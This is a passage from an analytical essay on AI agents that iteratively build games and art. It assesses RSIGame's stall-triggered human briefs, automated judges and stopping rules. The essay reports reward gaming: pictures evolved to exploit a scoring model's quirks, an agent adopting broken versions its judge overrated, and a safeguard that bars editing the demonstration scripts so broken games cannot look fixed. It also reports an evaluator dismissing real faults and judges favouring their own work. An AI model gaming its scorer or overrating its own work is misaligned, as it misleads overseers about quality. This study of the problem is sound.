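These figures are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and every score is a whole number, which would fit either a single rater or rounding. The study has no comparison group whose games went through three rounds without any information about taste. A first version that scores 1 for playability can only improve, and ordinary repairs to the controls could account for much of the change. The results also don't separate preferences that players stated from those that the system inferred, so they don't show that inference worked. Longer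 play is ambiguous too, because a third version with more content will usually take longer to play, and Chen and colleagues themselves warn that playtime alone doesn't establish a preference.

Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, examined the inference more carefully. They point out that a player who fails to collect items may be uninterested or may have had no opportunity. So that they would know the right answers, they programmed artificial players for a shooting game and set each player's eagerness to collect items and three other traits as numbers in its code. A language model then estimated the traits from a written record of play.

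In ordinary levels, the model's estimates of players' eagerness to collect items had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true values, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the players. Items in those levels appeared only when enemies died, so a player who fought little rarely had anything to collect. In a level with plenty of items, the correlation rose to 0.92. An early version of a generated game, with half its features missing, gives players few chances to show such traits.

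Guessing a player's profile wrongly may do more harm than not guessing at all. Lu and colleagues built game levels for artificial players of five different abilities and ran each combination once. Four of the five players survived levels matched to their inferred profiles, two survived levels set to one standard difficulty, and none survived levels built for the wrong profile. Single runs can't support precise conclusions, but a system that mistakes a cautious player for an aggressive one could clearly make the game worse for that player.

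Lu and colleagues also tried the method on 12 people, who each played one level built from their behaviour and another built from a questionnaire. The language model rated every participant's ability higher on the level built from behaviour. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid questionnaires, but the model only estimated how well people played, so its ratings don't show which level they enjoyed more.

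Even accurate inference would serve the player's taste, which may differ from the creator's. Suppose a designer wants a harsh, lonely game in which most people fail several times before they make progress. The system would treat players giving up early as evidence that the game should be easier, and making it easier would remove the quality she wanted. That may be the right correction for a studio that wants to keep its customers playing, but it would replace the creator's intention, which the film-making system CHIEF was meant to protect, with another version of average taste, calculated separately for each player.

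*PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the human player with language models too. The models play card games under five personas, including a Thrill Seeker and a Narrative Architect. After each game, the model rates 12 aspects of the experience, such as challenge and immersion, and separately gives an overall score. From many games, the system estimates how each aspect affects each persona's overall score. It then picks an aspect to increase or reduce, rewrites a rule to do so, and tests the result. It accepts the change only if that aspect moves in the intended direction and the predicted overall score rises.

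In Crazy Eights, for instance, the system let the Thrill Seeker choose between stopping and drawing again, up to three draws, and the persona's rating rose from 2 to 6. Across all five personas, the average rating rose from 2.93 for the original games to 3.33, 9.2% above the best competing method. The average gain was 1.17 for the Thrill Seeker but only 0.07 for the Narrative Architect. Chai and colleagues suggest that small rule changes can add risk more easily than develop a theme. Every player and rater in these tests was a model, so the results don't show whether a person who enjoys thrills would prefer the new Crazy Eights.

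## The case for calling a person only when progress stalls

The students who replaced Play2Code's machine player helped little in the early rounds and most in the later ones. Wu and colleagues take a similar approach to supervising their agent, RSIGame, which works alone as long as it keeps producing better versions of a game. When it stops improving the game, a person or a stronger model plays the best version and writes a brief, and the agent starts again in the new direction.

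Calling a person only when progress stalls is meant to save the reviewer's attention. She has nothing to approve until then, and the agent has already had a chance to fix the obvious faults, so she can think about what the game should become.

Calling a person only when progress stalls makes sense only if the agent improves its games a good deal without help, and if a brief then helps more than letting the agent continue alone. Wu and colleagues have strong evidence that the agent makes progress alone, but much weaker evidence that briefs add to it.

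### One round of RSIGame

RSIGame starts from a playable game that a model has already generated. At the start of each round, a component called the controller picks one question that can be answered by watching the game, such as "Does the enemy turn round at the edge of the ledge?" A question like "Can the game be improved?" is too broad, because nothing on the screen could settle it. The controller also picks the method of answering that uses the fewest resources, which may be to replay a recorded demonstration, extend one, or send a player into the game with new instructions. It is prompted to report when it has run out of well-founded questions instead of inventing work.

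An explorer then plays the game and records what happens. An editor receives a problem that has already been established, so it can spend its limited tool calls on the repair. It may change the game but not the demonstration scripts, since easier scripts could make a broken game look fixed. A verifier replays the new version, decides whether the intended change is visible, and lists any obvious faults, such as a frozen screen. The results go into a checklist of problems, priorities and outcomes, which the controller reads before the next round.

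The verifier caught 76.2% of the failures in the 48 revisions where checking the build caught none. Another model decided which revisions had failed, and the researchers reviewed the cases where its two verdicts differed. Nearly a quarter of the failures still got through, and later edits may build on them. RSIGame therefore needs a second check of whether a series of apparently successful repairs has improved the whole game.

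### Keeping the best version

Every three rounds, RSIGame records the current version and the best version so far being played with the same scripted inputs. A model compares the recordings without being told which version is newer or what the agent was trying to change. For each criterion, it gives each version 1 if the feature works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0 if it doesn't. It skips any criterion that isn't shown in both recordings. Each version's score is the weighted average of its marks.

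Before anyone has written a brief, the current version becomes the new best if its score is at least 0.05 higher. After a brief, RSIGame scores the brief's criteria and the original task's criteria separately. If B is the change in the brief score and T the change in the task score, the current version becomes the new best only when

B ≥ 0.05 and T ≥ −0.05.

If the brief has ten equally weighted criteria, for example, moving one from "works partly" to "works" would be just enough. The task score may fall slightly, so the agent can pursue the brief without preserving every detail of the earlier game. But each comparison uses the latest best version as its baseline, so small losses could add up. If four new best versions each lowered the task score by 0.05, it would fall by 0.2 in total without any of them being rejected.

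A brief also changes how RSIGame measures progress. When the brief arrives, the system rebuilds its criteria and gives the brief's items the most weight, so a version that the old criteria would have rejected can become the new best. Some of the measured progress after a stall may therefore come from the change in criteria. If the creator wrote the brief, this change is an advantage because the agent is working to a standard closer to hers.

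Wu and colleagues also tried declaring a stall after one, two or four comparisons without a new best version, instead of the usual three. Lower limits ended runs sooner but produced worse games, while a limit of three came close to the quality of much longer fixed-length runs.

Keeping the best version helped with *Lawn Guardians*, a game in which the player defends a lawn against zombies. Its benchmark score rose from 61.7 to 86.1 by round 12. An art change in round 6 and a feedback change in round 18 lowered the score, and RSIGame adopted neither. It stopped at round 21 and delivered the version from round 12. Play2Code, which delivers its latest version, reached 81.5 on the same game but finished at 65.7.

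### What the agent gains alone

These scores come from *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 140 game-making tasks. For each task, an agent submits a game and recorded inputs that demonstrate it. The benchmark replays those inputs, and a model scores the footage against a rubric that the agent never sees. Content depth and art each count for 35% of the score, and mechanics and screen readability each count for 15%. A game that doesn't run scores zero.

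Wu and colleagues gave RSIGame and Play2Code identical copies of each starting game, the same underlying models and up to 30 rounds. The table shows average scores out of 100 for games built in the Godot and Phaser game engines.

| Engine and model behind the first version | First version | After Play2Code | After RSIGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godot, GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 64.5 |
| Godot, Kimi K2.6 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 44.8 |
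| Godot, GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.5 | 38.6 | 49.7 |
| Godot, Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Phaser, GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| Phaser, Qwen3.8-27B | 40.0 | 48.7 | 50.2 |

RSIGame added 9 to 20 points in every row, at an average cost of $0.88 to $1.50 a game. In the first row, it improved 112 of the 140 games and made 16 worse. Its lead over Play2Code is large in Godot but smaller in Phaser, where the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes a related system, reports a similar pattern on 40 of the tasks. Play2Code helped weak games more than strong ones and sometimes made strong ones worse, while the paper's own system improved both.

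RSIGame might have gained these points by tuning its games to the demonstrations, since it replays the same inputs that the benchmark later scores. To check this, Wu and colleagues had other agents play 20 of the games without seeing the demonstrations or knowing which system had made each version. A judge that read their reports preferred RSIGame's version to the original for 17 of them, so most of the improvement seems real.

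The case against having a person review the early rounds is strong when an agent can add 14 points to an average game for about a dollar. Such an agent also sets a high standard for the brief. A guided game will nearly always beat the first version, because the agent would have improved it anyway, so the guided game should be compared with one that the same agent develops further without guidance.

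### Two directors and one fighting game

Wu and colleagues made this comparison with the fighting game *Alley Brawlers*. RSIGame produced new best versions at rounds 3 and 9, but the comparisons at rounds 12, 15 and 18 all failed, so it kept the version from round 9.

The agent had drawn a lit street behind the fight, but over the same rounds it had broken the fighters, whose bodies tore into smears when they moved. RSIGame's own comparisons counted these changes as progress and picked two new best versions, but on the benchmark the version from round 9 scored the same as the first. A stall detector of this kind cannot be more reliable than the comparisons it uses.

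At this point a person and a model, Claude Opus 5, each reviewed the same build as its director. Each could use up to 60 actions, such as key presses and clicks, and two resets. Watching did not count toward the limit. They saw the original task and a short summary of development so far, but no scores, code or logs, and neither saw the other's review. The person played in a browser, while the model played through text commands and received pictures of the screen after each action. Both then filled in the same four-part brief.

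After using all 60 actions, the person wanted better art and clearer instructions. They said the title and game-over screens were cluttered, the characters were ugly and needed redrawing in a comic style, and attacks had no visual effects. They also wanted the game to teach people how to play, because "right now I do not know what to press."

The model used 25 actions to play two full matches, one as each fighter, and never damaged its opponent. Each round ended in about 18 seconds with its fighter trapped in the left corner. It asked for a fair fight, in which the player's attacks and blocks work, the opponent is beatable, and the two fighters look and play differently.

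Wu and colleagues point out that the briefs don't overlap and that neither is the correct answer. The directors may still have run into the same fault. A player whose key presses seem to do nothing could conclude that she doesn't know the controls or that they don't work. If the controls were at fault, better instructions would not have helped much. Asking two directors would help in such a case, because each brief can expose a wrong diagnosis in the other.

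RSIGame then continued from the same build in three branches. The branch with the person's brief reached 62.0 on the benchmark, the one with the model's brief 61.5, and the one with no brief 60.0.

### How much the briefs added

The person's brief therefore raised scores by two points compared with no brief, and by half a point compared with the model's brief. To see how much such scores vary by chance, Wu and colleagues scored 529 finished games three times each, replaying the game every time. Among games that RSIGame or Play2Code had revised, the median gap between a game's highest and lowest scores was 0.87 points, but for a quarter of them the gap was at least 3.5 points.

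Half a point is well within that range, so the result gives no reason to prefer the person's brief to the model's. In a typical game, replay variation alone probably wouldn't produce the two-point lead over no brief, especially since each reported score averages three replays, which removes some of the noise.

*Alley Brawlers* may not be typical, however. Sports games varied most, with a median gap of 4.66 points, partly because their rubrics depend on how a match turns out in a short recording. A fighting game could have the same problem, but the benchmark has no separate category for fighting games, so its figures by category can't be used to check.

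A more serious weakness is that Wu and colleagues ran only one branch for each condition. If the agent started twice from the same build with the same brief, it would probably choose different problems and make different edits, and the two games could end up several points apart. Replaying a finished game doesn't measure this variation. Five or ten branches per condition would give a much better estimate of a brief's effect.

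The scoring also favored the person's brief, which asked mainly for art, over the model's, which asked mainly for a change to the mechanics. Art counts for 35% of the score and mechanics for 15%, so a ten-point improvement in art adds 3.5 points to the total, while the same improvement in mechanics adds 1.5. Making the fight winnable might matter more to a player than redrawing the characters, but Luo and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't measure whether a game is fun.

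The test also differs from how a creator would use this system. The game came from a benchmark task, and the score measured how well it met that task's rubric. Nobody had asked the human director what game they wanted to make, so anything they wanted that the rubric didn't cover earned no points. A designer who stalls on her own game knows what she is trying to make, which no other reviewer does. The human director had no such advantage over the model, so the test provides little evidence of how much a designer's brief would be worth to her.

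### The other five games

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on six games. Each game had one branch that used the person's brief, one that used the model's and one that had no brief. They report scores for all three branches only for *Alley Brawlers* and one other game.

That game is *Block Cascade*, a falling-block puzzle. The first version already had every feature the task required, and after nine rounds without a better version, RSIGame delivered the original. All three branches then restarted from that build and reached 50.0, the two with briefs by round 6 and the one without by round 12. The briefs may have saved six rounds, but they didn't produce a higher score.

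The branch with no brief improved a game that the same agent had just failed to improve. Wu and colleagues conclude that the improvement in this game came from the restart. They don't explain why, but the agent may have made different choices the second time. A stall in one run therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't make further improvements. A studio could restart a stalled run once, without a brief, and call a person only if the second run also stalls. The extra run would be a small expense compared with the human attention it might save.

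Wu and colleagues report branch scores for only two of the six games, too few to show how often a brief helps. In *Lawn Guardians*, one of the four games without branch scores, the brief led to visible changes, such as placing the sun on the lawn and keeping the zombies in their lanes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested guidance on only a few cases, and they leave open when to ask for it, how much is useful, and how human and model guidance differ.

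### Later stages against earlier ones

A director can write another brief each time the agent stalls, which divides development into stages. Wu and colleagues compared the best versions from the first three stages to find out whether the games kept improving. One agent played the earlier version and another played the later one, each with 40 actions and one reset, and both wrote factual reports without giving a verdict. A third agent read the two reports in random order and chose the better game or declared a tie. It chose the later version more often than the earlier one in every pairing, but the margins of error are wide because each pairing included only a few dozen games.

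Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that guidance can repeatedly restart progress. But the later version always had both another brief and more rounds of development, and no comparison included a version with only the extra rounds. In *Block Cascade*, extra rounds without a brief raised the score.

RSIGame's design also makes this result likely even if the briefs have no effect. Each stage starts with the previous stage's best version and replaces it only when a model judges a new version better, so another model should usually rate the stage's last version at least as highly as its first. A fairer test would give two copies of a stalled game the same number of further rounds, provide a brief for only one, and ask people to choose between the results without knowing which one had the brief.

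The second briefs show that guidance can change a game without raising its score. In *Alley Brawlers*, the second director noticed that the fighters often stood in the same space, which left the player unable to act. The next stage made the exchanges easier to follow, though the score didn't rise. In *Block Cascade*, the second brief led to a named game mode and a live clock. The agent first printed these over information already on the screen, and a later pass moved them apart. In both cases the agent acted on a direction it hadn't found by itself. No players took part, so it is unknown whether the games became better to play.

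### Whether a stall needs a person

Even if a stalled agent needs a new direction, a person may not have to supply it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrias, a system that writes and revises programs for problems whose solutions can be scored exactly. When the best score stops rising, a model reads the record of past attempts and suggests several directions that differ from one another and from anything already tried. Each direction guides a limited number of attempts, all starting from the best program so far.

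This is a better-controlled test of guidance than the one on *Alley Brawlers*, because Ai and colleagues ran the system three times with the suggestions and three times without. Removing the suggestions lowered the average score by 3.9% on a signal-processing task and by 1% on a geometry puzzle. The signal-processing loss was about three times the spread between runs, so a new direction at a stall can help, even when it comes from a model. But these programs can be scored exactly, so the test doesn't involve the judgments of taste that make human guidance attractive in creative work.

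The same experiments give some reason not to wait for a stall. EvoTrias normally begins with four different approaches, and starting with only one lowered the signal-processing score by 7.7%, about twice the loss from removing the later suggestions. Results with a single approach varied a lot between runs, so the comparison is rough. But if the starting point matters as much in games, a few minutes of a designer's attention before round one could help more than a brief at round 18.

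People can be far more useful when they know something that the agent can't work out. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o, a much older model, hints about how to plan difficult workplace tasks. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. Hints could guide the model toward solutions to those tasks, but a game has no correct solution. The nearest equivalent is the creator's own idea of the game, which the director test didn't include.

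A stall is also only one reason to call a person. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research plan for software agents, lists four situations in which an agent should ask for help: a rule requires it, the agent faces a trade-off it can't resolve from the available information, repeated failures suggest that more attempts won't work, or the agent has used up its budget. RSIGame's stall is closest to repeated failure. RSIGame isn't designed to call a person about a trade-off, although trade-offs are often where a creator's taste matters most. For example, if the agent can make a horror game clearer by lighting every room, the change may score well on its readability criteria, and the designer may not see the result until the game is no longer frightening.

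An agent that calls a person only when progress stalls could go wrong while its scores keep rising, and its supervisor would see the damage late. In *Alley Brawlers*, the torn fighters were already in the version RSIGame adopted at round 9, but the directors didn't see them until progress stalled at round 18. A modest change would be to send the creator each new best version as it appears, without making the agent wait for a reply. For this game, she would have briefly checked two versions and could have seen the torn fighters in the second, nine rounds earlier.

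## Can automated judges recognise good creative work?

RSIGame adopted the version of *Alley Brawlers* with the torn fighters because its automated judge scored it above the previous best. A person glancing at the screen would probably have objected. All three views of supervision depend on how common such mistakes are. If automated judges are reliable, a director who approves every keyframe spends time on decisions a machine could make. If they aren't, an unattended loop can't tell improvement from damage, and an agent that asks for help only when the judge's scores stop improving will ask at the wrong times.

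Developers use the word "judge" for models that do different jobs. A judge may assess whether a work functions, whether most people would like it, whether it is original, or whether it matches what one creator had in mind. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a game can run perfectly and still bore its players, and a picture that most people like can be wrong for the film it was made for.

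Automated judges already assess function well. Given PlaytestArena's list of observable behaviour, the judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. Reaching that standard can take several rounds of correction. The engineer at Anthropic watched an early evaluator find real faults in an application, then dismiss them as minor and approve the work. The engineer had to read its logs, look for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times to get reasonable results. Even then, the engineer tried a game-making tool that the evaluator had tested and got stuck behind a wall that the character couldn't jump. Developers can keep improving tests of function because everyone agrees that such a wall is a fault, but they have no comparable agreement to work from when they test for taste.

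### What an average rating leaves out

An aesthetic predictor is a model that takes an image and returns a number for how good it looks. Developers ask people to rate images, average the ratings for each image, and train the model to predict the averages. They then test it by comparing its scores with the average ratings for images it hasn't seen.

Averaging ratings hides disagreement between raters. Suppose half the raters give a picture 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 1. Its average is 5, the same as a picture that everyone rates 5. An agent that revises its work to raise the average will favour a picture that everyone rates 6 over one that half the raters love. The average also leaves out who the raters were and what the picture was for.

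In *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, the computer scientist Sam Goree calls the usual test backwards, because people's preferences are less stable than the programs that model them, and people are better at judging things directly. He built a phone camera with no shutter button, which takes a photo only when a predictor gives the scene a high rating. It was annoying to use, but people soon formed detailed ideas of which scenes each predictor would rate highly. They felt that a predictor worked when they could read its choices as a kind of taste, and otherwise it seemed random to them.

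Goree also points out that developers use these predictors to choose training images for image generators, which then reproduce the style that the predictors score highly. A predictor may therefore give a generated picture a high score partly because developers used a similar predictor to choose the generator's training images.

An early comparison with human taste used the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, which the non-profit organisation LAION trained on people's ratings of how much they liked images. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, compared its scores for 20 pictures of buildings with the average ratings of people recruited online. The predictor's scores accounted for 24% of the variation in the human averages. They all fell between about 4.4 and 6.1, while people used more of the scale. The fitted line was

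average human rating = −3.97 + 1.79 × predictor score,

so a rise from 4.5 to 6.1 in the predictor's score went with a rise from about 4.1 to 7.0 in the human rating. The predictor had some idea of which buildings people preferred but was poor at picking out the ones they loved or hated. Twenty pictures of one kind of subject can't establish much more than that, and the predictor is now several years old.

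### Model judges and the public

Many developers now use a general model instead to pick the better of two works. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compares such judges with the public. The benchmark tests models that write code to build objects such as crabs and bathroom sinks in Blender, a 3D modelling program. Visitors to its website see two unlabelled objects made from the same prompt, which they can rotate, and pick one, declare a tie or call both bad.

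Gao and colleagues showed four Google models the pairs from 2,508 of these votes, as still pictures from four angles. When the visitor and the model both picked a winner, they agreed 74 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges that read only the code agreed with visitors less often, 63 to 68% of the time.

Whether 75% is good depends on how often two visitors agree about the same pair, which Gao and colleagues don't report. The visitors were members of the public, and a professional 3D artist might notice different things. Each pair also came from two different models, so the objects probably differed more than two successive versions by one agent would, and the judges might find those versions harder to compare.

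The judges also rarely rejected both objects. Three of the four called both bad in fewer than 2% of pairs, compared with 8% for visitors. A judge that nearly always picks a winner can report progress from one version to the next when a person would reject both.

Another result in the same study seems to support automated scoring much more strongly, but only for comparing models overall. SigLIP-2, a model that measures how closely a picture matches a text or another picture, scored the output of 12 models. Its average scores correlated at 0.96 with the ratings that the models earned from visitors' votes. Averaging over many objects cancels out mistakes about single ones, so a score can be excellent for deciding which model generally builds better chairs and still be unreliable for choosing between two versions of one chair, as an agent has to do in every round.

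### When the score rises and the picture gets worse

A loop also tests a judge more severely than a single comparison. The agent makes many versions and keeps the ones that score well, which include both good work and work the judge overrates. The longer the agent searches, the more likely it is to find something the judge overrates, a problem called over-optimisation.

*Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (Fernando, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that evolves a picture to match a title. It starts with a set of random pictures. In each step, it picks two, has a model score how well each matches the title, and replaces the lower-scoring picture with a slightly altered copy of the other. A run has 100,000 steps.

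The scoring model is a dual encoder, which turns the picture into one list of numbers and the title into another. It treats the two lists as arrows and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they point the same way. Developers train the model on captioned images from the internet so that an image scores high with its own caption and low with others.

When the title was "scream", the picture at first grew to look more like a scream. It then became more abstract and looked less like one, while its score kept rising. Fernando and colleagues suspected "pathological overfitting", meaning that evolution had begun to exploit quirks of the scoring model. They judged the likeness themselves and didn't survey viewers, but the paper includes the sequence of pictures, so readers can check.

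The system also worked better when it was restricted to drawing with strokes and shapes. When it could set every pixel separately, it found pictures that scored highly but looked nothing like their titles. Fernando and colleagues began applying small random distortions to each picture before scoring it, so that a pattern that scored highly only in one exact position would lose its advantage.

They also removed marks from a picture titled "apple" to see which ones the score depended on. Most of the important marks belonged to the fruit, its leaves or the tree, but two were purple marks with no obvious connection to an apple. An agent revising this picture would have a reason to keep them, and its supervisor couldn't tell why from the score alone.

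Models are much better than they were in 2021, but agents still run into milder forms of the problem, such as the torn fighters in *Alley Brawlers*. The Anthropic engineer's evaluator generally scored web designs higher in later rounds until the scores levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

In such a loop, the agent should therefore keep earlier versions of its work so that a person can go back to one, and somebody should check the final version against a standard the agent didn't use while revising, such as PlaytestArena's hidden rubric.

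### The same loop on two tasks

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent's judgement or the score is at fault. They showed a model its own code for objects it had already built successfully, and pictures of each object from four sides. The model could accept the object or list its faults and rewrite the code, up to twice. It had built some objects from written descriptions and others from reference pictures, which it saw again beside those of its own work.

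For objects made from a description, SigLIP-2 measured how well the result matched the text. All five models' average scores rose after the review, by 0.003 to 0.009. Typical scores on this task are around 0.17, so the gain was a few per cent at most. In total, 215 objects scored higher after the review and 131 scored lower.

For objects made from pictures, SigLIP-2 compared the result with the references. Scores fell slightly for four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.009 from a starting level of about 0.8. Gao and colleagues describe the fall as uniform, but in their table the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose by 0.013, the largest change on either task. In total, 163 objects scored higher and 189 lower, so the reviews didn't help as they did with descriptions.

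On the picture task, the instructions told the model to leave the object alone when in doubt, so they can't have pushed the models into reckless changes. The system also restored the old version if the new one failed to render. Gemma 4 31B accepted 49 of its 119 objects at first look, far more than any other model, and still had the largest average fall.

Gao and colleagues blame the score as much as the models. They inspected some of the objects that had lost points and found several that looked better than before. SigLIP-2 gives more weight to overall appearance than to exact shape, so a model that corrects the legs of a table may lose points for changing its outline. They expect a stricter measure of geometry would reverse the result. They report no vote comparing the old and new versions, though they could have held one on their voting website. Without it, the experiment doesn't show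 whether the models made the objects worse or SigLIP-2 scored improved objects lower.

Errors with a clear right answer were much easier to repair. When a script crashed, Gao and colleagues gave the model the error message and up to two more attempts. Across 11 models, the share of scripts that produced an object rose from about 69% to 97%. They also gave several models 10 to 15 minutes to write, run and edit each script on their own. Nearly all the scripts then worked, but the agents' shapes were no closer to the reference than those from a single attempt, in cases where both produced an object.

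### Judges that favour their own work

In the Blender experiment, each model reviewed an object it had built. The Anthropic engineer found that agents reviewing their own work confidently praise results that a person would call mediocre, especially in design, where their judgement can't be checked with a test. Giving the review to a separate agent helped. That agent was also a language model and still inclined to be generous towards machine-made work, but the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

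A model that reviews its own work also has to know what good work looks like. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met that standard.

In an earlier round of the same project, which included graphic design, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic. The model included so much information that the result was hard to read, whereas an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In general, the models did worse when they had to infer a standard from examples or use judgement. They did well enough at the simpler task of making a basic chart that Epoch dropped it from the test and now partly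 automates it.

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own work and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference may be smaller in fiction. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, but their characters did affect their scores. A studio that uses another company's model as a judge to avoid self-preference therefore still has to choose which model's taste to rely on.

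A bias towards work from the agent's own family of models is also different from a bias towards machine-made work in general. Using another company's judge may fix the first, but it would do little about the second if all available judges share it. In that case, only a person, or a judge that a person has corrected, can supply the missing criticism.

### Teaching a judge one person's taste

The Anthropic engineer corrected an evaluator this way, and the account is useful because it includes the instructions. Asking whether a design was beautiful gave inconsistent answers, so the engineer asked whether it followed written principles. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, navigated it and took screenshots before scoring. The engineer also scored examples in detail for it to use as a reference, which brought its scores closer to the engineer's and made them more consistent between rounds.

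The craft criterion covers the hierarchy of type sizes, consistent spacing, colour harmony and contrast. The engineer calls it a check of competence rather than creativity, and the model usually passed it without help. The originality criterion is whether the design shows signs of deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do familiar marks of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.

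A criterion that lists known clichés can catch them, but it is less useful for recognising a new idea, since a page can avoid every item on the list and still have nothing distinctive about it. The list will also go out of date. If every agent learns to avoid purple gradients, they will all settle on something else, and a person will have to notice the new cliché and add it to the list.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's judgement. The generator had read the criteria too, and its first designs were noticeably better than designs made without them, before the evaluator gave any feedback. Running the generator with the criteria but no evaluator would separate the two effects, but the engineer reports no such comparison for the design work. The engineer also didn't ask other designers to check the evaluator's scores. The account shows that one person can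 move an automated judge towards their own taste, but not how close the judge came to it.

Fitting a judge to a creator's intent is harder when the intent is private or still changing. Fernando, who also paints and makes prints, gave the image-evolving system the title "Jungle in the Tiger", which recalled for him emigrating from Sri Lanka as a small child and daydreaming in the bath about a tropical paradise. The scoring model had no access to these memories and could only compare pictures with the words. He loved the resulting pictures, which reminded him of 1950s pulp film posters, although they captured none of what he had meant.

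Two days later he thought the work was a mess and doubted his own critical ability. After a week he knew how to make it much better. A judge trained on his opinion from the first day would have approved work that he later rejected. A reward model trained on average taste would have matched his later judgment even less.

### How far people agree

Defenders of automated judges can reply that human judges also disagree, so a model should be measured against the level of agreement between people. If two designers prefer the same version of a page 75% of the time, it makes little sense to reject a model because it agrees with one of them only 75% of the time.

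That is fair when the aim is to please an audience, but how much people agree depends on how researchers ask them. Offerman had people assess her 20 buildings by several methods and measured the consistency of each group's answers with Cronbach's alpha, which is at most 1. When people chose between two pictures, alpha was 0.82 for one set of ten buildings and 0.92 for the other. When they dragged ten pictures into order, it was 0.41 and −0.82.

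Only 6 of 19 participants ranked the ten pictures consistently when they repeated the ranking task, whereas 95% of those who saw one pair twice chose the same picture both times. Offerman suspects that ten pictures were too many to compare at once. A researcher who used the ranking task to measure human agreement would therefore set the standard for automated judges far too low, and a mediocre one would seem as good as a person.

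Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a high alpha can show that a group's average is stable even if any two members often disagree. Raters may also agree about buildings more than usual because, as Offerman notes, designers generally want everyone to find their buildings pleasant to look at.

A judge can also match people's overall ratings and still miss many of the weaknesses they notice. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. As a panel, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. Yet all eight reviews together left out between a third and a half of the weaknesses the human reviewers had named. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more alike but no closer to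 the human ratings.

CHIEF's simulated viewers could share blind spots in the same way, although research papers differ from films and games. If 50 of them are built on the same model and none flags a scene as dull, that is much weaker evidence that the scene is engaging than the same result from 50 people.

Agreement between people is also the wrong standard for judging whether work fits one creator's intent, because other designers may all prefer the smoother chase that the director rejected. The relevant standard is how consistently the director makes the same choice on different days, and Fernando's change of mind suggests that she won't always do so.

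### A test that would settle the question

A decisive study would use pairs of versions from real loops, because an automated judge has to choose between such versions. Professional illustrators, writers, composers and interface designers would each describe a work they wanted and let an agent develop it. Each creator would then pick the better version in each pair without knowing which was newer, and choose again a week later. Other professionals and members of the intended audience would make the same choices, as would several automated judges, including some from a different model family than the agent. A few hundred pairs in each field would distinguish a judge that agrees with the creator 75% of the time from one that agrees 85% of the time.

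Some pairs should compare the agent's version with one that a person has revised, to show whether the judge prefers machine-made work. The researchers should also report results from early and late rounds separately, since a judge that chooses well between two rough drafts may fail once the agent has spent 30 rounds learning what it rewards.

A studio that makes games for a wide audience could rely on a judge that agrees with players as often as they agree with one another. A director should ask for a judge that agrees with her about as often as she agrees with her own earlier verdicts when she reviews the same work a week later. If the judge met that standard for the first ten rounds and then got worse, she would know roughly how long she could let the agent work unsupervised.

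## Can an agent tell when to stop?

Even if a director knew that her agent's judge was reliable for ten rounds, she would still have to decide how many rounds the work needed. An agent that makes this decision itself can carry on too long or stop too soon.

Measures that keep an agent from stopping too early tend to make it run too long, and vice versa. Suppose a game-building agent keeps handing over games with an unfinished second level, so the developer has the software send it back to work whenever it tries to finish. The agent no longer stops early, but it now makes needless changes to finished games until something else ends the run. If the developer then adds a tight round limit, it will cut off games that need more rounds.

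Agents sometimes stop early because they expect to reach a limit. The engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't fully fix this, but handing the work to a fresh agent with written notes did. The next model the engineer used, Opus 4.5, had largely stopped doing this, so rules written around one model's stopping behaviour can go out of date quickly.

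### Loops that nothing ends

Ordinary error handling can cause an endless loop. Hou and colleagues found one in a virtual assistant that Nvidia had published. The assistant sends the conversation to a model. If the reply contains neither text nor a request for a tool, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each empty reply adds another copy of the message, so each call sends a longer conversation than the last. The assistant has no limit on retries, time or spending, so the loop ends only when the model returns a usable reply.

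Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan that looks for this fault by analyzing code without running it. It translates projects written with eight agent frameworks into a common description of their loops, model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits. It uses this description to build a graph of which steps can lead to which others, then finds the paths that return to their starting point. It keeps a path if no effective limit covers it and each repetition can call a model or tool or add to the stored text. A language model then removes likely false alarms, and people check the rest.

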